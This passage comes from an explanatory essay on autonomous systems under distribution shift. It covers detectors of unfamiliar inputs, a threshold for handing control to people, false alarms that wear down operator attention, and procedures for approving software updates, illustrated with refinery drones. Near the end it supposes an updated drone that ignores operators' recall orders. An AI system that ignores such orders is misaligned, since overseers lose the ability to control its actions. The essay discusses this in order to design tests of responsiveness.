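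A scene can look familiar even when the system needs to respond to it differently. A dark line on blistered paint looks just like a crack, and the yard beside the first-aid post looks the same after an operator has banned flights over it. Hodge and colleagues point out that two objects with very different meanings may share a shape or texture, so a detector that relies on those features cannot tell them apart. A detector that examines only images also cannot detect that orders have stopped arriving.

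An unfamiliar input may be harmless. A repainted tank is new to the drones but no harder to photograph. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing and judge safety by how accurately a detector finds unfamiliar data. They also distinguish the operating envelope from the conditions the software has learned. A Chinese road sign lies outside the envelope of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the software may have seen too few examples to recognise the sign. A detector that checks only whether the car is still in Europe would not flag the rare sign.

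### Giving up control beyond a measured shift

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, proposed that a system must stop or hand over to a person when the data have shifted by more than a measured amount. They tested this on networks that had learned to steer a simulated car from camera images. They made each image brighter or darker by shifting every pixel value by the same amount, on a scale of 0 to 255, and compared the networks' steering with that of the conventional controller that had produced the training data.

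The network steered acceptably when the shift was 40 or less in either direction. At 80 it was at the limit of following the road, and at 120 it was barely steering. In use, a car does not know the size of the shift, so Sikar and Garcez estimated it by comparing a new image with one from training. Their preferred measure counts how much of the two images' colour distributions overlap:

overlap = Σ min(P(v), Q(v))

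where P(v) and Q(v) are the shares of pixel values equal to v in the two images. The result is 1 for identical distributions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Sikar and Garcez would let the network steer only while the overlap is above 0.40.

They published the overlaps for twenty pairs of images, each with the second image made both darker and brighter. Counting these shows what different cut-offs would do:

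| Cut-off | Images rejected at a shift of 40, where steering was acceptable | Images accepted at a shift of 80, where it was not reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| 0.40 | 15 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| 0.50 | 24 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The proposed cut-off stopped the network in every dangerous case, but also in more than a third of the cases where it could have continued. A lower cut-off would have caused fewer needless stops but missed nearly a quarter of the dangerous images.

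Sikar and Garcez call their experiment a toy example, and it covered only uniform changes in brightness. Their measure ignores where the pixels are, so cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them would leave the overlap at 1. The network steered from recorded images, so its mistakes did not change what it saw next. The results concern steering error, a matter of competence.

Later detectors can be much more accurate on narrow problems. In the 2026 experiment with the simulated walker, a detector recognised the heavier torso almost perfectly, but this hardly improved the walker's ability to walk. Broader problems remain difficult. Hodge and colleagues report that detectors still do worse on unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data than on obviously strange ones. Some methods that pick up very fine differences also fail when the images contain slight noise, which would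 be a serious weakness in smoke.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose the drones spend 1 per cent of their hours outside the operating envelope. A detector raises an alarm in 95 per cent of those hours, and also in 5 per cent of normal ones. Over 10,000 hours:

| | Hours | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 100 | 95 |
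| Inside the envelope | 9,900 | 495 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, are real. If the drones leave the envelope in 0.1 per cent of hours, the share of real alarms falls to about 2 per cent.

An operator who checks each alarm will find nothing wrong about five times out of six. She then has reason to check later alarms less carefully, especially if she has eleven other drones to watch. If she ignores half of the alarms, real or false, she will respond to 47.5 per cent of the real changes, although the detector still flags 95 per cent of them. The figure of one half is an assumption, and only an experiment with operators could show how quickly their attention fades. The drone could instead stop automatically at every alarm, but about five in six of its stops would be unnecessary.

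The detector's designer can adjust the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting catches 80 per cent of real changes and gives false alarms in 1 per cent of normal hours. Over 10,000 hours, it gives 80 real alarms and 99 false ones, so 45 per cent of alarms are real. Compared with the earlier setting, it gives 396 fewer false alarms but misses 15 more changes (20 instead of five). The stricter setting is therefore worthwhile only if a missed change does less harm than about 26 needless stops.

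Stopping can do harm even when a system really is outside the conditions it was approved for, and this makes false alarms more harmful. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an October 2025 case in which a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a motorway near San Francisco that it was not approved to use. The car stopped in the lane because there was no shoulder. A little over two minutes later, a driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain.

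Combining several sources can improve an alarm without this trade-off. In odds, the 1 per cent is 1 to 99, and one alarm multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If two drones raise alarms in the same hour and their errors are independent, the probability of a real change is

(1/99 × 19 × 19) / (1 + 1/99 × 19 × 19) ≈ 78 per cent

A fire usually affects many drones at once, so simultaneous alarms are a useful clue at the refinery. But low sun could also mislead twelve copies of the same detector at once, so an alarm from a different kind of instrument, such as the refinery's own smoke sensors, would be better confirmation.

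### Approving an updated system

Once the refinery knows that its drones fail in smoke, the manufacturer can retrain them. Hodge and colleagues note that after a lasting change in conditions, engineers may need to retrain the detector as well as the main software, and must revise the operating envelope and the documented argument that the system is safe. Until they make those revisions, the safety evidence applies to the old software, which is no longer flying. If the drones make 1,000 test flights a month and the manufacturer updates them monthly, each version can complete at most 1,000 flights without a failure, so the upper bound on its failure rate never falls below 0.3 per cent.

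Operators also have to relearn the system when it changes. A drone that used to slow down before it lost its way may now keep its speed until the last moment, so operators lose a warning sign they relied on. An update can weaken supervision even when it improves the software. Zhao and colleagues expect that as self-driving software gets better, test drivers will become less able to intervene when needed, because they will trust the car more and follow the situation less closely. The researchers therefore warn against treating a drop in interventions as proof of safety.

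Approving each update by comparing it with the previous version is risky too. If regulators accept any version whose error rate is at most half a percentage point higher than the last, ten updates can add five points even though each one passes its test. Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep".

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, designed a procedure that limits this drift for medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration then required such software to stay fixed after approval, but was considering letting manufacturers make changes under a protocol agreed in advance. Feng's procedure repeats the same steps in every period:

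1. The manufacturer proposes a new version and may not alter it afterwards.
2. The procedure estimates the error of every version proposed so far from recent cases with known outcomes, and calculates a cautious upper limit for each.
3. It excludes any version whose upper limit is too high, and gives the others weights that determine how much each contributes to a prediction.
4. Hospitals use the result and collect a new batch of cases.

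The software may also abstain for a fixed penalty δ, leaving the decision to someone else. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for abstaining, and the procedure accepts a version only if the upper limit on its error is at most 0.12. A new version has an estimated error of 0.05, but the estimate is based on so few cases that the upper limit is 0.13, so the version can't be used yet. After another batch of cases, the limit falls to 0.09 and the version can go into use. If no version qualifies, the software abstains.

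How readily to approve updates depends on how stable conditions are, which nobody knows beforehand. Feng therefore runs many approval strategies side by side, from cautious to optimistic, and weights each by

e^(−η × its total loss so far)

where η sets how fast the weights change. With η = 5, a cautious strategy with a total loss of 0.30 and an optimistic one with 0.45 would receive weights of about 68 and 32 per cent. Feng proves that the average loss over time stays below δ plus a small margin. In simulations and on real data, the procedure approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable and abstained more often when performance kept dropping.

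The guarantee assumes that conditions change gradually, so that no version's error differs from its recent average by more than a fixed amount, V. A slow change in a hospital's patients might meet this condition, but a refinery fire would not. The procedure also needs correct answers for recent cases, which the refinery would not have while smoke remained. Because the guarantee concerns an average, it can still hold when one very bad week is offset by many good ones.

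Feng's loss counts wrong predictions, so the procedure protects competence but not responsiveness. A refinery that adopted it would need a separate requirement for responsiveness, or an update that took sharper pictures could be approved even if it ignored recalls. For example, each new version might have to obey 300 test recalls in every approved condition, which would be evidence that it ignores fewer than 1 per cent of recalls in each. Covering clear air, wind, rain, darkness and a weak radio link would take 1,500 recalls per update. Most could be done in a simulator, but the operators should give some on the real site so that they learn how the new version responds before they have to rely on it.
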